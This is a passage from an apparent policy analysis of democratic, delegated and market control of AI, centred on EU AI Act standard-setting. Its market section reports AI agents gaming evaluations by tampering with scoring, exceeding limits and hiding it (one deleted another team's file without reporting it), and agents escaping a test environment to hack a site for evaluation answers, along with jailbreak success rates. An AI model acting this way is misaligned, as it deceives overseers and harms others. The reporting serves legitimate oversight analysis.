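| Authorisation | Which tests must the system pass, and with what scores? | Electing several winners, with medians for numbers |
| Training data | What mix of sources should it learn from? | Dividing a whole into shares |
| Labelling | What if people label the same example differently? | A vote on the true label, or a record of the disagreement |
| Design | How much energy is extra accuracy worth? | Electing one winner, perhaps with vetoes |
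| Fine-tuning | Which principles belong in the constitution? | Electing several winners |
| Use | Which sources may the system consult after release? | Shares, vetoes or general principles |

The danger of a cycle is clearest in the design stage, where only one of several candidates can win. Choosing a constitution is more like electing a parliament, since several principles can win, and different rules can produce very different documents from the same votes. Suppose a constitution has room for ten principles. Everyone approves the same five, 60% of people also approve a second five, and the other 40% approve a different five. If the most popular principles win, the majority fills all five remaining places. A proportional rule gives the majority three and the minority two. A rule like the one in the public constitution, with the two camps as its groups, leaves all five places empty, because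 each contested principle has no support in one of the camps.

The proportional rule looks fairest, but a model's constitution doesn't work quite like a parliament. A model with two opposed principles has to act on one of them as soon as a user asks a question, while members of a parliament can bargain over each law. Whoever consults the public should therefore ask about conflicts between principles as well as the principles themselves.

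Numerical proposals are easier to combine. If five people propose 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20% as the maximum error rate for a medical system, the average is 6.2% and the median is 3%. If the last person exaggerates and says 90%, the average rises to 20.2% but the median stays at 3%. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians because they limit the influence of outliers and strategic voters.

A mini-public could similarly help with catastrophic risk when experts agree on the chance of a disaster but not on how large a chance is acceptable. It could hear both sides, set the limit at the median of its members' answers, and leave the measuring to specialists. Members would not need to know how to test a model, but they would need to understand what a one-in-a-thousand chance means. That is difficult, though a capable chair can explain it with examples and check that people have followed.

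Bachmann and colleagues point out that it may be unclear after testing whether a system has met its requirements, so deciding that may take another collective choice. Anthropic made this judgment alone in November 2026. Bachmann and colleagues also expect developers to cite technical constraints as a reason to disregard the public, especially on design.

One proposed test checks whether public input has any effect. A tester compares the answers a system gives with and without people's stated preferences, and counts how often people prefer the answer given without them. If people's input regularly makes the answers worse for them, something has gone wrong. This test is more useful than asking whether a company treats all participants equally, because a system that ignores everyone also treats them equally.

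Bachmann and colleagues have not yet tried their framework on a real system, and they leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each group deserves. They would like people to settle such questions democratically, perhaps through a council that takes expert advice, but that brings back the problem of deciding who may vote.

### Control by law

Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks that holding individual developers to account is not enough, because some harms come from using a system at all. After Kentucky withdrew a faulty automated system for detecting welfare fraud, for example, social workers still lacked the skills they had lost through automation. He distinguishes between weak and strong forms of democratic control.

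Weak control covers only the state's own use of AI and has three requirements. First, the government must tell citizens which systems it uses and for what purpose. Second, a law that citizens can influence through fair elections must authorise each use, or range of uses. An agency could not then buy a predictive system the way it buys a word processor. Third, someone independent of the executive must supervise the result.

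For the last requirement, Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows from Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China. Sun proposed a separate branch of government that could audit officials, censure or impeach them, and order corrections. Taiwan still has such a body, the Control Yuan. Other countries might be able to do a similar job without a new constitution, through an agency whose board members are appointed by the legislature and can be removed only for good cause.

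These conditions are demanding, so "weak" is a misleading name for them. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the AI systems they use, but many entries lacked even basic figures on accuracy or fairness when he examined them. The United States is also far from meeting these conditions, since in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans rested on a contract.

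Strong control extends to private companies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that people develop themselves through their relationships with others, so they should have a say in activities that shape those relationships, including employers' monitoring of workers. He proposes a national citizens' assembly to decide the general purposes for which AI is permissible and the values it should embody. Further assemblies, with members from the groups affected, would write rules for particular fields, such as policing or care of the elderly. Their decisions would be binding.

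His assemblies would mostly decide which uses to permit or prohibit, and sometimes who may use a system and where. He does not want the public to supervise every technical detail. In an Amazon warehouse, for example, society might set broad rules about tracking technology, while the workers' representatives watched how managers applied them.

He answers the objection about ignorance in a similar way. Citizens can decide what values a system should serve without choosing its training data, and an expert secretariat can help them. Because the secretariat could end up running the assembly, he wants it to include several disciplines, and suggests that members could hear and cross-examine competing experts. This answer is convincing for deciding whether to use AI in child protection, but less convincing for a threshold that depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of research, because even choosing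 which expert to cross-examine then takes some knowledge.

An assembly with strong control would also compete with parliament if it met all the time, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons would have it meet at intervals to consider whether technology had changed enough to reopen the debate. National assemblies could also contradict one another. He proposes international forums to settle these disputes, but concedes that states are unlikely to accept binding decisions from them. A country could keep systems that break its rules out of its own market, but a dangerous model running elsewhere could still harm its citizens.

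### Control of what AI is made from

Laws restrict what the owners of AI may do with it. The economist Maximilian Kasy looks instead at how the owners came to be in charge. *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (Kasy, 2025) starts from the textbook definition of AI as a system that maximises a measurable objective. Kasy argues that people usually object to a system's objective rather than its failure to achieve it. If a program works perfectly at screening out job applicants who might join a union, the applicants' complaint is with whoever chose that aim.

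In practice, the people who choose are those who control data, computing power, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls the means of prediction. He explains why so few of them exist by quoting a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models:

error = A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28 + L₀

Here N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, A and B are constants, and L₀ is an error that no model can eliminate. The small exponents make progress expensive. Halving the first term takes a model about 7.7 times as large, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much data. Better algorithms have reduced the cost since the formula appeared in 2022, but leading developers still need more computing power than universities and charities can afford.

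The most capable models need data centres, which are hard to hide, so a government could control who builds these models by regulating the data centres. This qualifies Bogiatzis-Gibbons's claim that it is generally hard to control which models people build, because many need only coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection. His claim does hold for a small program that sorts job applications.

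Kasy also explains why control over one's own data is not enough. A health insurer could learn to predict a disease from volunteers' records, with technical safeguards that prevent it from learning anything about any one of them. Each volunteer loses nothing by taking part, but the insurer can then refuse cover to everyone who shows the signs, including people who never shared their data. Because the harm comes from the pattern and not from any one record, individuals cannot prevent it by withholding consent, so they have to decide together what the insurer may predict.

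He proposes letting the people a system affects choose its objective. A randomly selected group could meet regularly, study the issues and make decisions, much as a jury does. Another possibility is liquid democracy, in which everyone may vote on every question or pass their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. People with no interest in AI could then rely on a friend who follows it, but a few celebrities could collect millions of votes.

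Kasy is confident that the public can debate AI objectives because they are well specified, however complicated the technology is. This is much truer of a program that maximises clicks than of a general assistant. A language model learns to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and an assembly could not tell from either aim whether the model will help someone design a pathogen. The participants in the public constitution had to write their objectives in ordinary English, and their principles left plenty of room for interpretation.

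Public ownership would give citizens the strongest formal claim over all these decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés also recommend exploring other models of ownership, arguing that rights to participate will achieve little while developers hold the economic power. But a state laboratory does not automatically answer to the public. Its director might answer to a minister who wants the surveillance that Bogiatzis-Gibbons's weak control is meant to prevent. Citizens would therefore need weak control over a public laboratory at least as much as over a private one.

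## Handing the decision to standards bodies and drafting groups

Even when a law is made democratically, someone still has to write the details. The European Union's AI Act has 113 articles, but few contain a number that an engineer could test a system against. Its legislators left most of those details to others. Private standards bodies are writing technical standards for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and surgery, and a group of independent experts led the drafting of a code for the most capable models. Such delegation can be sensible, but it tends to hand over decisions about what the public has to put up with along with the technical work.

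### What a legislature can keep

Members of a parliament rarely know how to measure whether a medical AI system is reliable, and they don't have time to learn for every product. A committee of specialists can also update a test without reopening a law that took three years to negotiate. Delegating also lets parties avoid settling their disagreement about how much risk to allow, because they can all vote for the word "acceptable" and leave others to define it.

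A legislature that delegates can still keep a good deal of control:

| What it can keep | How the AI Act does this | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | The law requires risk management, good data, human oversight and accuracy | Very different standards could fit the same broad words |
| A veto | The European Commission can refuse to recognise a standard, and Parliament or a member state can object to one later | The Commission decides what to do about an objection |
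| Deadlines | The Commission sets a delivery date | A date cannot make a committee agree |
| Review | Courts can interpret the law, and legislators can amend it | Both usually act after companies have started using the standard |

The veto looks like the strongest of these powers, but using it when no replacement is ready leaves companies with a law to obey and no guidance on how to comply.

In 1958, in a case brought by the Italian steel company Meroni, the European Court of Justice ruled that authorities could delegate clearly defined executive powers to an outside body, but not wide discretion over policy. Lawyers disagree about whether this limit applies to standards, which companies are formally free to ignore. It is still a useful test, because it separates narrow tasks, such as deciding how to measure a system's error rate, from policy choices, such as deciding how many errors people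 must tolerate.

### Turning "acceptable" into a test

Article 9 of the Act shows how hard it is to separate the two. It applies to high-risk systems, which include CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Providers must identify the risks of these systems and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable", so the provider makes the first judgement. For most uses outside regulated products, such as hiring, the provider can also certify its own system.

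Suppose a program screens CVs, and testers find that it wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women. Half of the qualified applicants are women. A standard could turn "acceptable" into any of these tests:

| Possible test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The average error rate is at most 5% | 5% | Pass |
| The error rate for each sex is at most 5% | 6% for women | Fail |
| Qualified women get through at least 80% as often as qualified men | 94 ÷ 96 = 98% | Pass |
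| The error rate for women is at most 1.25 times the rate for men | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | Fail |

All four tests use the same measurements. An engineer can do the arithmetic, but choosing a test means deciding whether the number of mistakes matters more than who suffers them. Among 100,000 qualified applicants, the program would wrongly reject 2,000 men and 3,000 women. Anyone who chooses the first test accepts, on the women's behalf, that 1,000 more women than men will be wrongly rejected. As in the argument from inductive risk, they make this value judgement before anyone has measured anything.

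Under the Act, a committee of the standards bodies drafts the test, national standards bodies vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to recognise it as a *harmonised standard*. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume it has complied with the matching part of the law. Companies may comply another way, but they then have to prove it, so most will probably follow the standard.

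The Commission's checklist for reviewing draft standards makes this job awkward. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. If a committee fixes a maximum error rate, it interprets "acceptable", but if it leaves the figure to the provider, it leaves room for arbitrary choices. The committee could instead require the provider to write down its limits before testing and give reasons for them. This makes it harder to change the limits after seeing the results, but the provider still chooses them.

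Even defining "risk" involves a choice. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could satisfy the Act's quality management rule. It concluded that the standard could not, partly because the two define risk differently. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, chiefly those of the organisation using the standard, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A bank whose credit model wrongly refuses poor applicants might face little risk under the standard's definition while doing considerable harm. The Commission noticed the difference, which is a point in favour of its oversight.

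### The expert group and its red lines

The Union's process began in June 2018, when the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise it. Its 52 members came from universities, companies such as Google, IBM and SAP, and civil-society groups such as the digital-rights organisation Access Now. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. The group's first task was to write ethics guidelines.

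The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were assigned to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger (2019) writes in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that the chair asked them to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives and some other members then insisted on dropping "red lines" altogether. The April 2019 guidelines use the term "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted four ethicists among the 52 members, and thought industry had used the exercise to delay real regulation.

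This is the account of one disappointed member, and a group with more ethicists might not have agreed on the red lines either. But it fits how such groups work, since members with opposed interests who must agree on a text tend to drop whatever some of them strongly dislike, much as contested principles dropped out of the public constitution for Claude.

In June 2019 the same group brought back one of the red lines by recommending a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. Legislators later put prohibitions into the Act, which now bans nine practices, including social scoring. The ninth ban, which took effect in December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Act still doesn't ban autonomous weapons, because it doesn't cover military AI, and none of the nine bans is on systems that people can no longer understand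 or control. Legislators were free to restore the red line on social scoring because the guidelines were only advice, but a group whose text has legal effect is harder to correct.

### The committee that writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and in May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that the committee's working groups draft the standards. One group, led by the association Small Business Standards, is writing the standard on risk management, so the group's experts will be the first to decide how to handle the word "acceptable".

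When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment and then vote on it. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and warn of problems but don't draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together.

It is hard to find out who sits on the committee because the membership list gives no employers and the code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a questionnaire from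 March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be accurate. A self-employed consultant might count as a consultancy in the first and as an independent in the second, and people who answer questionnaires may differ from those who don't. The Commission admits it has no official statistics. It also argues that industry's large role is reasonable, since companies have much of the expertise and will be the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to have companies on the committee, but it doesn't settle what share of the seats they should have. Job applicants rejected by a CV-sorting program will never use the standard, but it affects them as much as anyone.

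Money also influences who takes part. The EU pays four organisations to represent groups that might otherwise be absent. Their average annual grants, for work on all standards and not only AI, are:

| Organisation | Represents | Annual EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 |

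If an expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, the trade unions' grant pays for fewer than four people to follow standards for every product in Europe. A large AI company could easily send that many to JTC 21 alone. The Commission found that EU money mostly covers these organisations' costs, but that they still find it hard to contribute because the process is long and expensive. ANEC nevertheless has experts in every working group, and the trade unions lead a task group on making the committee more inclusive. ECOS seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions. None of the four is a national standards body, so they can argue about a standard but cannot vote on its approval.

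### A code for the most capable models

Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, while negotiating the Act. The rules would apply from August 2025, but no European standards for these models existed, so the Act provided for a code of practice that the Commission's AI Office would help organise.

The Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among them. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

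Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Nearly everyone could speak, but the chairs decided what to do with the comments. The second draft required every company with a highly capable model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made that assessment optional. In the final version, these companies must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, but they have more freedom to decide which ones matter.

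The safety chapter again uses the word "acceptable". Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, justify how they will use them to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The legislature left the meaning of safety to the code's drafters, who let companies set the limits. Anthropic would still write its own thresholds under the code, but would have to explain them to the AI Office.

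By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

The code still needed interpreting after it was published. One commitment requires companies to decide which of their staff are responsible for serious risks, and more than a year later the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to read it. The study separates overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. It offers a checklist based on legal analysis and on practice in other safety-critical industries. The study is useful to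 companies that want to comply, but it also adds another layer of experts between the legislature and the rule.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the high-risk standards in April 2025 and a second in August. The Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. That was 41 months after the original request. EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. The other standards, including the one on risk management, were still in development that month, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026.

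Legislators had meanwhile postponed the obligations, partly because the standards were late. The Commission had proposed starting the rules once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final dates by which they would apply regardless. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, and so kept the decision about timing for themselves. Parliament adopted the changes in June 2026, and the member states gave final approval at the end of the month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

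| Type of AI | Rules apply from | Technical rules available |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | One harmonised standard |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | One harmonised standard |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | The code, with no presumption of conformity |

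The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks that the high-risk rules demand too much and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The episode is also a warning about using deadlines as a means of control. When the standards bodies missed their deadlines, the legislature postponed its own. It had little choice, since enforcing the law on time would have punished companies for a delay they had not all caused. But if missing a deadline postpones the law, a committee with members who want the rules to come later has less reason to hurry.

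The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, so companies rely on the code. The AI Office treats the code as a practical way to comply, but only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission began enforcement in November by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including figures on computing power and test results.

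### Is there a democratic deficit?

A democratic deficit exists when people must live under rules that their representatives did not really make and cannot easily change. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the AI standards were creating such a deficit. It objected that the public could not see the standards committee's minutes, its members or their interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

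Secrecy matters more because the standards are effectively law. In a 2016 case about building stone in Ireland, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled that an "overriding public interest" entitled two non-profit groups to see such standards, which standards bodies normally sell (Euronews, 2024).

The Commission replied to Anjinho that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission recognises it, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission may well be right in law, but its position gives citizens a right to read a standard only when it is too late to influence it. The public comment stage partly makes up for this, but it comes after the experts have settled most of the text, and a reader of the draft can't tell which compromises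 produced it.

Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* makes a wider criticism, based on two sources of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* comes from people taking part in a decision, and *output legitimacy* from the decision working well. Unver thinks the Act has more output legitimacy than input legitimacy, because experts largely settle acceptable levels of risk and trade-offs over fairness. Treating these as matters of compliance makes political choices look technical. Unver would involve citizens who are not experts. The argument rests on democratic theory, with no measurements of how the standards turn out, and it may overrate the Act's output legitimacy, since most of the standards do not exist.

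The Commission defends this approach first by pointing to its record. Since 1985 the EU has put essential requirements in its laws and left the technical details to standards, which has spared legislators a great deal of work and helped companies sell the same products across Europe. But toy standards mostly concern injuries that everybody wants to prevent, while a standard for hiring software must also deal with disagreements about fairness, so success with toys is only modest evidence that the approach will work for AI.

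The Commission also argues that it keeps control before, during and after the drafting. It writes the request, watches the work, and can refuse the result or withdraw recognition later, so the delegation is revocable. It cannot rewrite a standard's technical content, but it can send the text back or write its own "common specifications". It told Anjinho that it had no plans to write these, although it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. The standards bodies have a strong bargaining position because nobody is ready to replace them.

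As evidence of openness, the Commission points to the grants, the task group on inclusiveness and the public comment stage. It rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's suggestion that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That would exclude people who work for AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a persuasive argument against excluding them but a weak one against disclosing who they are, since companies could keep their seats even if the public knew which ones they held.

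On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request could embarrass the Commission, but the Ombudsman has no power to enforce it.

The argument that standard-setting has a democratic deficit is weak when a committee decides how to measure something, since voters gain little by choosing a statistical method. It is much stronger when the committee decides how much harm is acceptable or leaves that decision to the provider. Legislators could narrow the deficit without writing the whole standard by requiring the committee to list its value choices separately, with the alternatives it rejected, and voting on that list before the Commission recognises the standard. For the CV-sorting program,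 they would vote on which of the four tests to use and leave the sampling to the engineers.

### A hundredfold in two years

AI may be changing too fast for either legislation or delegation, though delegation is supposed to be quicker. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the evaluator METR (2026) tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. For tasks that mostly involve software, this length now doubles about every 3.6 months.

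If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year standards process. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. By the end of the process, models would manage tasks of up to 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

The average European standard takes six years, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to reduce this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The same calculation for processes of different lengths gives:

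| Process | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the code of practice | About 9 months | 2.5 | 6 times |
| A two-year standard | 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |
| The proposed average | 48 months | 13.3 | 10,000 times |
| The present average | 72 months | 20 | 1 million times |

The last row is not a believable forecast, because it implies tasks of 27 million hours, or about 15,000 years of one person's work. The trend could slow long before then. If the doubling time were twice as long, growth over two years would be tenfold rather than a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase in task length also doesn't make a model a hundred times as dangerous. But even if the trend is only roughly right, a committee that starts work today cannot know what its standard will have to cover.

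How much this matters depends on the standard. A limit on how often a CV-sorting program may reject qualified women will probably still make sense in two years, but a rule for supervising AI agents may not. If its drafters assume a person will check each finished piece of work, then by the time the rule takes effect, each piece could be something that would have taken that person more than a year to produce.

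Drafters can keep a standard from going out of date by making it vague. "Test the model against the most serious attacks known at the time" will last much longer than a list of attacks, but it lets the provider decide which attacks are serious. Because AI changes quickly, committees have a reason to leave value judgements to companies, even if no company has asked them to.

### What faster procedures give up

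In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up by deciding to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed AI drafts, and to skip the final vote on a standard if the national bodies had approved it at the public comment stage. Small groups usually write faster, but they favour people who were already active and can attend at short notice. Without the final vote, the national bodies lose their chance to reject a text if the drafters ignored their comments.

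Common specifications would be faster still, because the Commission could write them without waiting for the committee to agree. Responsibility would also be clearer, since Parliament can question a commissioner much more easily than a working group. But the trade unions, consumer groups and small firms that have spent years learning how the committee works would have less influence, and industry would provide less technical help.

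The code followed a middle course. Drafting took about nine months and involved nearly 1,000 people, but many of them had only two weeks to read and answer a long draft. That is easier for a company with a legal department than for a charity whose one AI specialist has other work. The Act's Advisory Forum, which exists to bring commercial and non-commercial views to the Commission, did not hold its second meeting until November 2026, 16 months after the code appeared.

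A company that revises its own policy moves fastest. Anthropic could change its threshold on AI research in July 2026 without consulting anyone outside the company, which kept the rule up to date but gave the public no part in it. Private regulators competing for customers might also move quickly, but they would raise different problems.

The Commission's reform is meant to speed up standard-setting and widen participation. It would set clearer deadlines, allow interim texts, and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. It would also strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Writing for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) welcomes the reform in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and criticises the present system for adapting poorly to software. Small firms are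 more cautious. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three associations support the aims but ask for stronger representation. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal.

Making fast rules temporary would reduce the conflict between speed and participation. A small group could write a test in three months, and the test would lapse after a year unless a wider group had examined and renewed it. People left out of the first decision would get a say in the second, with a year of evidence. An error could still do a year's damage, so this would suit correctable risks better than catastrophic ones. The expiry date would also have to hold, and after two missed deadlines and a postponed law, companies might reasonably expect the EU to extend a temporary test when the review was late.

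## Letting markets decide

Market steering is appealing partly because it is fast. A company that dislikes its AI supplier can often switch within days, and an insurer can raise a price at the next renewal, while European standards bodies needed 41 months to produce one harmonised standard for AI. It is also appealing because nobody has to define "acceptable" for everyone, since each buyer or investor decides how much safety is worth. Market steering covers four mechanisms, and each can fail while the others work.

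| Mechanism | How it could make AI safer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers choosing | Customers pay more for safer models | Visible differences in safety, and dangers that fall on the customer |
| Investors and insurers | Risky developers pay more for capital and cover | Losses that reach the developer, and enough data to price them |
| Reputation | Developers avoid accidents to protect their good name | Accidents that become public and that people can trace to the right developer |
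| Licensed private regulators | Firms compete to supervise developers cheaply and well | A government that can measure the results and is willing to remove licences |

### Harm to people outside the deal

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not part of it. Suppose a safeguard against misuse would add $20 a year to the price of an AI subscription. The safeguard is worth $5 a year to the subscriber and a total of $50 to everyone else, who would otherwise be slightly more likely to suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic. It is worth having, because it brings $55 of benefit for $20. But even if everyone is honest and well informed, subscribers who consider only their own interests won't pay $20 for something worth $5 to them, and a developer that leaves the safeguard out can undercut one that includes it.

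*The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) describes market pressure and developers' ethics as a first line of defence. This defence works when the interests of developers and customers coincide, but much less well when they don't. Tao's example of success is cybersecurity, since few people would use an insecure AI system. That is plausible when customers' own data are at risk, but less so when an attacker uses their system to harm someone else, because they may never notice.

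The usual remedies for externalities are taxes, regulation, and liability, which lets victims sue. If courts made the developer pay the $50, the developer would add the safeguard to save money. All three remedies come from legislatures and courts, so a market can deal with harm to outsiders only after some other process has decided what counts as harm and who pays for it.

### What buyers can see

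Customers can easily compare the prices of two models and quickly notice if one is slow, but safety is harder to compare. Most public safety data come from developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

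Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

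| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to a business, and brand is a poor guide to them, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Markets should be good at correcting cheating, because the customer usually suffers from it. If an agent fakes a test result, the company that paid for the work gets broken software.

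Gray Swan's attacks got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological weapons in 2.9% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 6.2%. Most customers will never ask for help making a biological weapon, so they benefit from the stronger safeguards only as members of the public, and they may lose a little if those safeguards also block innocent questions about biology.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because they give the chance of success in a single attempt, and an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would get past the first model's safeguards at least once about 77% of the time, and the second's about 96% of the time. The apparent twofold gap between the models would then matter much less against a patient attacker. Some people are that patient. In a prize competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million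 attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times.

Even specialists have incomplete information. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes using an automated monitor to find cheating in the institute's own evaluations. Because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more meaningful, but buyers have to take the scores on trust.

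Even when buyers can see how safe a model is, they may choose one for other reasons. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record's account of the report lists the models' attractions as low cost, easy customisation and good performance, and does not list safety among them. Models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test.

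This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chairs were making a case against Chinese technology, and a buyer who says that a model "works well" may partly mean that it doesn't cheat. Running a downloaded model on one's own computers can also protect confidential data, which is a kind of safety, but again one that protects the buyer. The chairs' remedy was to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they evidently did not expect private buyers to correct the problem.

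The chairs want the government, as a large customer, to demand safer products. But a large customer can also demand fewer limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

### A good name

Reputation can work even when customers understand nothing about testing, because they hear about accidents. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Four months later, OpenAI released the model that later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Embarrassment may have contributed to that improvement, but OpenAI also had ordinary commercial and safety reasons for wanting agents that follow instructions.

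Developers' reputations depend on what becomes public, so developers have a reason to hide accidents as well as prevent them. Reputation works best as a check when accidents are small, because there is time to learn from them. If a developer caused a pandemic, the damage to its reputation would come too late to prevent the harm.

An industry can also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American electricity companies realised that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The precedent is encouraging, but the companies acted only after an accident, were not competing to build ever more powerful reactors, and faced a government regulator that could close a plant if it ignored the inspectors.

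### Investors and insurers

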